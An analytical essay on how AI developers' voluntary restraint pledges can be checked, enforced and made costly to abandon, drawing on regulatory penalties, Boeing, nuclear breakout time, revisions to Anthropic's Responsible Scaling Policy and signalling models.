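AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a violation would bring in $50 million, the higher penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it only from 98% to 94%.

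The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under them yet. The penalties apply to breaches of duties set by the Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, so breaking a voluntary promise is an offence under the Act only if it also breaches one of those duties.

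American law on deceptive claims covers a wider range of promises, but the Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can seek an order, and a company that breaks the order then faces penalties of up to about $53,000 per violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for allegedly breaking such an order. Most cases about exaggerated claims about AI have involved small companies and small sums. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 in 2024 over false claims about their use of AI.

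The table assumes a developer with a turnover of $10 billion that would gain $50 million from one violation and lose it if caught.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 98% | No penalty announced |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, here $300 million | 14% | No fine apparent; powers began in August |
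| FTC, first deceptive claim | Usually no fine | 100% | Orders and small settlements |
| FTC, breach of an existing order | About $53,000 per violation | Depends on the number of violations | $5 billion from Facebook in 2019 |

These are maximums, and a regulator that has never imposed one may not be willing to. A large fine deters less than the formula suggests if everyone expects the authorities to waive it.

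### Boeing's broken agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The company admitted that two of its employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept certain promises, including one to build a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

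The agreement carried a serious threat, because prosecutors could revive the charge and use Boeing's own admissions against it. But the agreement did not require an independent monitor, and Boeing reported on its own progress.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the promised compliance programme. Boeing maintained that it had honoured the terms.

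What followed was mostly more negotiation:

- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years.
- In December 2024 the judge rejected that deal. He objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to the court's small part in supervising Boeing.
- In May 2025 the government, now under a new administration, agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.
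- In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, although he thought the agreement failed to secure the necessary accountability.

Boeing did pay more for being found in breach, but prosecutors never carried out the threat that was supposed to make it keep its promises. They had reasons to hesitate, since a trial is uncertain and a conviction can endanger the government contracts of a company that the government also depends on for military aircraft. A frontier AI developer with defence contracts could be in a similar position. Enforcers are more likely to look for a way to avoid using a penalty when it is harsher.

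The FAA acted faster but imposed a smaller sanction. Within weeks of the accident, it stopped Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. It did not have to prove a crime first, and it kept the limit until October 2025, when its inspectors were satisfied that Boeing could safely build 42. The limit cost Boeing sales for as long as the problem lasted, which gave the company a reason to fix it.

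### Adding a consequence to the pledge

As written so far, the example pledge lets outsiders prove a breach but gives no one the power to act on it. A contract could give someone that power without a new law.

| Question | Added wording |
|---|---|
| What does a breach cost? | The developer deposits $100 million with the custodian before training ends. An undisclosed breach forfeits all of it to a public body. |
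| What happens to the gain? | The developer stops all forbidden use at once and discards any code or research that the model produced in breach of the pledge. |
| Who decides? | An arbitrator whom the developer did not choose rules within 30 days. Neither the developer nor the custodian can waive the penalty. |
| What if the developer reports itself? | It keeps the deposit if it reports the breach within a week, but only the first time. |

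An auditor who examined 20 of 200 launches had a 35% chance of finding at least one of four breaches. If those four breaches were worth $50 million together, the deposit would have to exceed $90 million to make the breaches unprofitable. Checking 60 launches would reduce the required deposit to about $16 million. A developer that objects to the size of the deposit could therefore offer more auditing instead.

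The waiver for self-reporting is adapted from the Audit Policy, and in this example it has to be complete. With a 35% chance of detection, a developer that stays silent expects to lose 35% of $150 million, or $52.5 million. One that confesses loses its $50 million gain. A $5 million charge for confessing would raise that loss to $55 million, making silence cheaper. A developer can't profit by breaking the pledge and then confessing, because it has to give up whatever it gained.

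A deposit set before training may be too small by the time the model is ready. If a rival's launch raises the gain from breaking the pledge to $500 million, a $100 million deposit deters a breach only when the chance of detection is at least 83%.

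## Testing how easily the restraint can be undone

If a rival's launch makes a pledge too expensive to keep, the developer can break it or change it. Changing it is usually safer, because the developer can then immediately do what the pledge used to forbid without breaching it. A checker therefore needs to know how hard the pledge would be to undo, as well as whether the developer has kept it so far.

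A pledge not to launch a technology is weaker if the organisation can revisit it at any time. Reversibility is useful in a release, though, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off when somebody finds a dangerous flaw.

### Four measurements

To test a pledge, the checker picks the first act it forbids, such as an engineer using the new model to write code, and works out what would have to happen before that act could take place.

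1. **Time to resume.** List the steps the developer would have to take and add up the longest chain that must happen in sequence. Leave out anything it could prepare in advance without breaking the pledge.
2. **Cost.** Count what the developer would pay to change course, but not what it would have spent anyway.
3. **People who must agree.** Count those who could refuse and keep their jobs. Five executives who answer to one chief executive are closer to one person than to five.
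4. **Notice to outsiders.** Estimate how long after the decision somebody outside would find out, and from what evidence.

The first and last measurements together show how much time outsiders would have to respond:

warning time = time to resume − time until outsiders notice

If resuming takes 120 days and outsiders would notice after 30, they have 90 days to object or call a regulator. If resuming takes one day, they find out 29 days after the work has resumed.

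### Breakout time

Arms control has dealt with this problem for decades. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that a principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament, and in 2010 they committed themselves to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency together. Each is weak without the others. Other countries won't be reassured if a country destroys its warheads in secret, or if inspectors watch it put them into storage but it can soon take them out again. No disarmament is completely irreversible, because the scientists still know how to build a bomb, so the practical questions are how long rebuilding would take and who would see it.

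The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how the time needed to undo restraint can be estimated. *Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build the bomb. American officials estimated Iran's at two to three months before the agreement, which aimed to raise it to at least a year and keep it there for a decade. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. With a breakout time of one year, if inspectors had detected an attempt to produce the uranium for a bomb within a month, other governments would have had about 11 months to respond.

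Some of Iran's steps were easier to undo than others. Iran filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete but only put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. By February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. The agreement did not prevent this, but the breakout time took years to fall, and inspectors reported much of what Iran was doing as it happened. In February 2021 Iran also cut back the inspectors' access, which made further breaches harder to notice. An AI developer could likewise end an evaluator's access before resuming forbidden work, so a checker should treat the loss of access as a possible first step towards resuming it.

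### Four ways of holding back

The table applies the four measurements to a hypothetical developer whose model takes four months and $200 million to train. All times and costs are illustrative.

| Form of restraint | Time to resume | Cost of reversing | Who must agree | When outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a finished model unreleased | An hour for internal use, a week for a launch | Almost nothing | One engineer for internal use, the chief executive for a launch | A launch at once, internal use perhaps never |
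| Delete its weights | Four months, or an hour if a copy survives | $150 million, or nothing if a copy survives | Whoever controls the training budget | Within a month if the cloud provider reports large jobs, perhaps never if a copy survives |
| Do not train it | Five months, including preparation | Nothing beyond the original budget | Whoever controls the training budget | Within a month if the cloud provider reports large jobs |
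| Give up the computing capacity | A year, or a month with an option to rent it back | $100 million in higher prices | The board and an outside supplier | When the supplier receives the order, if it may tell anyone |

The example pledge uses the weakest form, since the developer keeps a finished model on its own machines. The developer could strengthen the pledge by encrypting the weights and splitting the key with the outside custodian, so that no engineer could run the model without both halves. The testers would still get access, and the custodian would know if the developer asked for its half early.

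Deleting a model's weights may be a less drastic step than it looks. A developer can show that it erased one copy but can hardly prove that no others exist, because the weights fit on a few storage drives. Even if it deletes every copy, it still has the training data, the code and the researchers who know what worked. Retraining should therefore cost less than the first attempt, and the cost should keep falling as methods improve, so a checker should re-estimate it at least once a year.

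Giving up computing capacity provides the longest warning of a reversal, but only if the chips leave the developer's control. Chips switched off in the developer's own building can be turned back on, just as stored centrifuges can be reinstalled.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it then met. Because Anthropic set that standard and will judge whether it has met it, it could resume training without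 anyone else's agreement. The public learned of the delay only when Amodei announced it on 30 November, and probably would not see an early restart, though METR's staff inside the company might.

Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself will try 14. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report 30 days to comment, so a reviewer who used all 30 days would finish more than two weeks after a 14-day wait had ended.

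### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so the changes to this pledge are unusually well documented. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required Anthropic to have the matching level ready when a model reached certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the "commitment to pause the scaling" of models if safeguards fell behind as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

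The policy always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

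Anthropic made two smaller amendments shortly before a requirement took effect. In the first version of its policy, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, and in May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Also in May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

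Anthropic gave reasons for both. It said that capability thresholds did not fall neatly into levels. It also said that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. Those reasons may be sound, but outsiders had little time to question them before the standard applied.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied commitment to pause.

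| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release, unless the escape clause applies | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required in principle, though largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | No public roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |
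| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The two situations are narrow. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The first may seldom arise, since Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is ruled out if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

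Williams and Freund note that the starting point also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because a company without that evidence keeps the safeguards it started with.

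Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. In April it added that it might pause in situations beyond those it had listed, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The November delay is consistent with that wording. But Anthropic was already free to pause, and a checker couldn't use the wording to prove a breach.

### A correction or a broken promise?

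Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. It had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also left the question ambiguous, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished.

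Government action had also been slow, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

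These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument can justify almost any release, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival. It would be more persuasive with a limit, such as a level of danger at which Anthropic would stop whatever others did.

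Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively and then became more positive. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment nobody would follow. They also valued the new reports and roadmap, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

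They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences may make its reports more candid, but it also gives outsiders much less reason to care whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise people had relied on. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* says the company "quietly gutted" its central safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation on the day of the change.

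Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on the old commitment, and agrees that pausing just because an old document required it might make no sense. He still thinks Anthropic should face consequences for making a promise it was always likely to break. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

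The two sides agree on more of the facts than their argument suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement that merited criticism, and included himself in that criticism. Well before the rewrite, a review of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* warned that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that its presentation was misleading.

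Thomas also disclosed that many staff had been able to see early discussion of a policy like the new one since January 2025. Outsiders who decided to join Anthropic during the following year, or who cited its policy to defend voluntary commitments, didn't know that the company was considering dropping the pause. This is a stronger ground for complaint than the change itself, and earlier notice would have answered much of it.

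### Google and Axon

Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced them with a version that had no such list. Google promised instead to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

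Google's old promise was easier to check than its commitment to due diligence. An outsider with a copy of a contract could tell whether Google was building a weapon, but could argue indefinitely about whether its due diligence was adequate. Once Google dropped the list, it could build weapons without breaking its word, though dropping the list did not show that it had begun to do so.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, changed course on face recognition by starting a trial. In June 2019 its outside ethics board advised that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature "at this time". In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon's chief executive called this early-stage field research, not a product launch. Barry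 Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the lack of public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. He and eight other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan for drones armed with Tasers.

Axon's 2019 decision was useful to a checker because its stated reason could later become outdated. The board had wanted far better accuracy, equal performance across ethnic groups, and democratic approval in any place that used the technology. A checker could therefore compare the Edmonton trial with those conditions. Greater accuracy would justify reopening the question, but it would not meet the condition of democratic approval.

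| | Anthropic | Google | Axon |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the promise lasted | About 2 years 5 months | About 6 years 8 months | About 6 years 5 months |
| Room for change in the original | Could revise the policy, with an escape clause | Warned that the list might evolve | "At this time" |
| Main reason for the change | Rivals, unclear tests and slow governments | Global competition | Research into improved technology |
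| Outside consent | None, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a consulting role | None apparent | None from the original ethics board |

All three companies had left themselves room to change, so permission in the original text can't separate a correction from a retreat.

### When a promise ought to change

A revision is an honest correction if the organisation has learned that the old rule did not serve its purpose and the new rule serves it better. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said that the shorter interval had forced staff to test more often but less thoroughly. An outsider could check that explanation by comparing assessments from before and after the change. If the later ones are no more thorough, the change has only reduced the amount of testing required.

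Changing a pledge because it has become harder to keep deserves more suspicion, since a pledge is meant to hold under that pressure. It also helps to check whether other changes tightened or loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its policy by giving the trust power to demand outside reviews. In July it loosened the policy by guaranteeing a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to every staff member with regular clearance. A mixed record like this is more consistent with real learning than a series of changes that all make the policy easier for the company to follow.

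Permanent commitments can also do harm. Anthropic's first policy set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. The company later concluded that the abilities it had described did not require ASL-3 safeguards. If it had been unable to change the rule, it would have spent money and staff time on the wrong danger. A promise never to release a model would keep it from hospitals trying to defend themselves against criminals who had obtained an equivalent. Deleting a model's weights destroys evidence, because investigators can no longer run the model to find out why it misbehaved. And if every pledge had to be permanent, cautious lawyers would advise companies to make none.

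### Rules for changing the rules

A pledge can leave room for correction while making withdrawal slow and visible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave, but only after giving three months' notice and stating the extraordinary events behind the decision. North Korea showed how a country can weaken such a rule. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would be out the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993.

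Anthropic's rules set no minimum notice for a change, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose the change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which can't veto it.

Anthropic keeps a better record than its notice rule requires. It posts old versions of the policy and marked-up copies showing recent changes, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or significantly modified. One entry shows that in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing safeguards, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and marked it as completed on 6 October. Readers can therefore compare the result with the original goal.

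The example pledge already requires 60 days' notice and exempts models in training from any change. These additions would help outsiders tell a correction from a retreat:

| Question | Added wording |
|---|---|
| What must the developer explain? | It publishes the facts that have changed, when it learned of them, and every existing or planned model that the old text would hold back and the new text would not. |
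| Who must consent? | The body that draws the testing team by lot must approve any loosening. The developer may tighten the pledge without asking. |
| Can old notice count later? | No. If the developer withdraws or postpones a change, the 60 days start again. |
| What if the rule itself causes harm? | The same body may suspend it for up to 30 days and must publish its reasons at once. |
| Can the developer leave the pledge? | Yes, after 60 days' notice, but every model already trained or in training stays covered. |

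The list of affected models would be especially useful when a company redefines a threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady overall progress would not cross its threshold for automated research, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company argued that the threshold was meant to capture the start of an acceleration. A list would show whether any of its models had crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

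A developer that announced its departure from the pledge today would need about 180 days to finish a model outside it, with 60 days of notice followed by a four-month training run. Outsiders would know about the departure throughout, but the notice requirement can't stop a developer that is willing to be criticised for six months. A body that can refuse consent, by contrast, could block a looser rule. The developer would then have to keep the old rule or leave the pledge openly, and it could not describe leaving as a clarification.

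## Weighing what the restraint costs

A developer that lets an outside body veto changes to its pledge gives up some freedom. That sacrifice is good evidence to outsiders of the developer's good intentions only if a developer with worse intentions would have refused to make it.

The economist Michael Spence set out the reasoning in 1973 with an example about job applicants. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, but employers can't tell them apart. He assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive. Each unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 but a productive worker, who finds studying easier, only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying is worth an extra 1.

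If employers require 1.5 units, qualifying costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive one 1.5, so only productive workers qualify and employers can tell the two types apart. Economists call this *separation*. If employers require only 0.8 units, both types qualify and employers learn nothing from the qualification, which economists call *pooling*.

A measure therefore helps to identify genuine restraint when it burdens a dishonest organisation more than an honest one. An AI developer that opens its access logs to auditors pays for staff time whether or not it has been honest, but a dishonest developer also exposes its breaches. A donation to safety research costs both developers the same, so it does not help to tell them apart.

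### When the cost falls

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applied the idea to leaders who want other governments to believe them. A leader can *sink costs* by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops, or *tie hands* by creating a later penalty for backing down, usually punishment by voters. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this also made war more likely.

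In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider promises to hold back rather than threats to fight. They describe four kinds of cost and a fifth mechanism that removes the option of breaking the promise.

| Mechanism | When the organisation pays | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Builds a $50 million safety laboratory before announcing a pledge |
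| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funds a team of outside inspectors every year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Deposits $100 million with a custodian |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Signs a contract with a penalty for breach |
| Foreclosure guarantee | No penalty, because breaking the promise becomes very hard or impossible | Gives the custodian half of the key that unlocks the model |

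Real actions often combine these kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, but also improves a state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. States sometimes bluff in his model, unlike in models with only one kind of cost.

A foreclosure guarantee would be the most reassuring of the five, but Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet provide one for advanced AI. Developers can't reliably make a model refuse certain requests. Outsiders would also have to be sure that no undisclosed model existed, which is the completeness problem again. And a model that kept to its limits might still help to build a successor without them.

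### A model of two states

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure a rival that feared American AI. The rival might expect AI to give the United States a large enough advantage to threaten the rival's survival, and might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest don't claim that such an advantage is possible, but the fear of it could be enough to start a war.

In their model, State A is developing the AI and State B is the rival. A is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by using its advantage against B, or aggressive. A knows which it is and B does not. The game has three steps:

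1. A chooses a signal with a cost of *m*, which may be zero.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it does, each side loses *c* and the game ends.
3. If B does not attack, A obtains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back.

The table gives the payoffs when A ties its hands, meaning that it loses *m* only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive state gains *V* by exploiting its advantage, and B then loses *L*, which is more than it would lose in a war.

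| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| A exploits its advantage | −*m* | *V* − *m* | −*L* |
| A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if *c* is 30, *V* is 100 and *L* is 200, B does better by attacking when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above *c* ÷ *L*, or 15%.

Suppose instead that A sinks the cost, so that it pays *m* in every outcome, and that B will attack unless A pays. A restrained A prefers paying to fighting only if *m* is no more than 30. An aggressive A can pay, wait and then exploit its advantage, leaving it with 100 − *m*, which is better than losing 30 in a war as long as *m* is below 130. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state is therefore far too high for the restrained one.

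In Spence's example, the signal is easier for the better type to send, but here it is equally hard for both types, and the worse type gains more from being believed. Installment costs also fail to separate the types, because A bears them whether or not it holds back.

Tying hands instead lowers an aggressive A's payoff from exploiting its advantage to 100 − *m*. Holding back gives it 0, so once *m* reaches 100 it has no reason to exploit. A restrained A would have held back anyway, so B can safely leave either type alone. A reducible cost has the same effect, because A loses its deposit only if it breaks its promise.

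### Restraint that hides intention

If B thought before the promise that A had a 50% chance of being aggressive, it should still think so afterwards, because both types would make the promise and keep it. A mechanism strong enough to make both types comply secures restraint, but B can't tell from A's compliance whether A wanted it.

Accepting the penalty is no more revealing. An aggressive A accepts it willingly, because a binding promise leaves it with 0, while refusing would bring a war in which it loses 30.

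In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), a large enough penalty for backing down makes even a state that lacks resolve carry out its threat, while a small one lets it bluff. The paper notes that there is little evidence that public embarrassment is usually a severe enough penalty to bind a leader. A pledge backed only by reputation may therefore neither restrain a developer nor reveal what its leaders want.

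In another signal that Sawada and colleagues propose, a state commits to a rule before it knows how determined it will be in a crisis. The rule specifies which visible action the state will take if it turns out to be determined and which if it doesn't. The action needn't be expensive, because the state can no longer choose to fake it. A developer could do something similar by arranging, before testing starts, for the custodian to publish a notice whenever a model fails. The notice would cost almost nothing, but if testing finished without one, outsiders could infer that the model had passed.

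### When a promise separates the types

Patell and Guest show that tying hands can separate the types if waiting is costly for an aggressive state. It might fear, for example, that B will develop its own AI and erase the advantage. If holding back costs the aggressive state *r*, separation requires two things:

- *V* ≤ *m* − *c*, meaning that the penalty exceeds the gain from exploitation by at least the cost of a war.
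- *c* ≤ *r*, meaning that holding back is at least as bad for the aggressive state as a war now.

With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 130 and the cost of holding back at least 30. The table shows what an aggressive A would do if B were ready to believe its promise.

| Penalty for breaking the promise | If holding back costs it nothing | If holding back costs it 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Promises, then exploits | Promises, then exploits |
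| 120 | Promises and holds back | Promises, then exploits |
| 150 | Promises and holds back | Refuses to promise, and B attacks |

The last cell is the only one in which a promise would show that A was restrained. There, an aggressive A would lose 50 if it promised and then exploited its advantage, 40 if it promised and held back, and only 30 in a war, so it would not promise. B learns whether A is restrained, but it has to fight a war with every aggressive state it identifies.

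### Growing power and changing leaders

A penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking a promise at the time the temptation arises, which may be years after the promise was made. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that matters today may be trivial to a state that AI has made much richer, and a state that no longer needs others may not care what they think.

A fixed penalty also becomes less of a deterrent as a company grows. According to Particle News, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by the time it submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus. Over that period, a $100 million deposit would have fallen from 0.7% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. A deposit set as a share of revenue would have grown with the company.

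Patell and Guest suggest that a state could house AI chips in another country and keep using them remotely. If the state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This also avoids having to decide when to return a deposit, which is difficult because a state that knows the date can wait until then to break its promise. In the example pledge, the custodian should keep the money for as long as the pledge covers any model.

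Intentions can also change, because new leaders arrive and old ones change their minds. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained A has a chance *p* of turning aggressive before it obtains its advantage, B should attack when *p* is above *c* ÷ *L*, which is 15% here. Their formula assumes that a newly aggressive state would exploit its advantage, but such a state would hold back if the penalty still exceeded the gain. A change of leaders is therefore most dangerous when the penalty has already become too small to outweigh the gain, because the promise then depends on the sincerity of people who have left.

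B only has to put the chance of exploitation below 15%, though, so it can remain somewhat unsure of A's restraint. Patell and Guest think that several modest measures together might achieve this if B already doubts that A will obtain the advantage or want to use it. If B is sure of both, they expect reassuring B to be very difficult.

### From states to companies

Much of the model applies to AI developers. Their leaders know more about their own intentions than outsiders do, and insincere developers want to look restrained as much as sincere ones do. Their leaders and profits also change.

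It might be impossible to punish a state with an overwhelming advantage, but a court can still penalise a company for breaking a pledge. Enforcers don't always seek the penalty, as Boeing's case showed. The company's staff can also leave, or tell outsiders what they know. A developer whose researchers joined because of its promises therefore has more to lose by breaking them than one whose researchers came for the pay.

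Competition makes it harder to interpret a developer's refusal of a strict pledge. A restrained state in the model loses nothing by holding back, but a sincere developer may refuse because it could lose customers to a rival. Outsiders who distrust a company also have milder responses than war, such as passing a law or buying from someone else.

We can adapt the model to allow for this. Suppose that holding back would cost any developer $200 million in profit. The leaders of a sincere developer would give up $150 million to avoid the harm, so to them the net loss is only $50 million. The penalty for breaking the pledge is large enough that every developer that signs it will keep it.

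| Cost of refusing to sign | Sincere developer | Insincere developer | What a signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Refuses | Refuses | Nobody signs |
| $100 million | Signs | Refuses | The developer is sincere |
| $300 million | Signs | Signs | Nothing about sincerity |

A signature is most informative when the pressure to sign is moderate. This fits the finding that American factories were more likely to keep commitments they made without an explicit threat. It also means a refusal under light pressure is poor evidence of bad faith.

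### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

In February 2026 the American government pressed Anthropic to give up a restriction it had chosen for itself. Patell and Guest list Anthropic among four companies that received Pentagon awards of up to $200 million in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises an appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on 26 February.

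President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon also ended its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports.

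Anthropic could have accepted the terms and would have kept the business, so the refusal was restraint. How much it cost is less clear. In court filings listed in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's executives described these losses:

| Business affected | Amount | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
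| All public-sector work expected in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | At risk if defence contractors left |
| Sales expected through one partner | Over $100 million | Partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One contract | $15 million | Paused |
| One financial technology customer | $5 million | Contract halved from $10 million |
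| Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 | "multiple billions" | Possible reduction |

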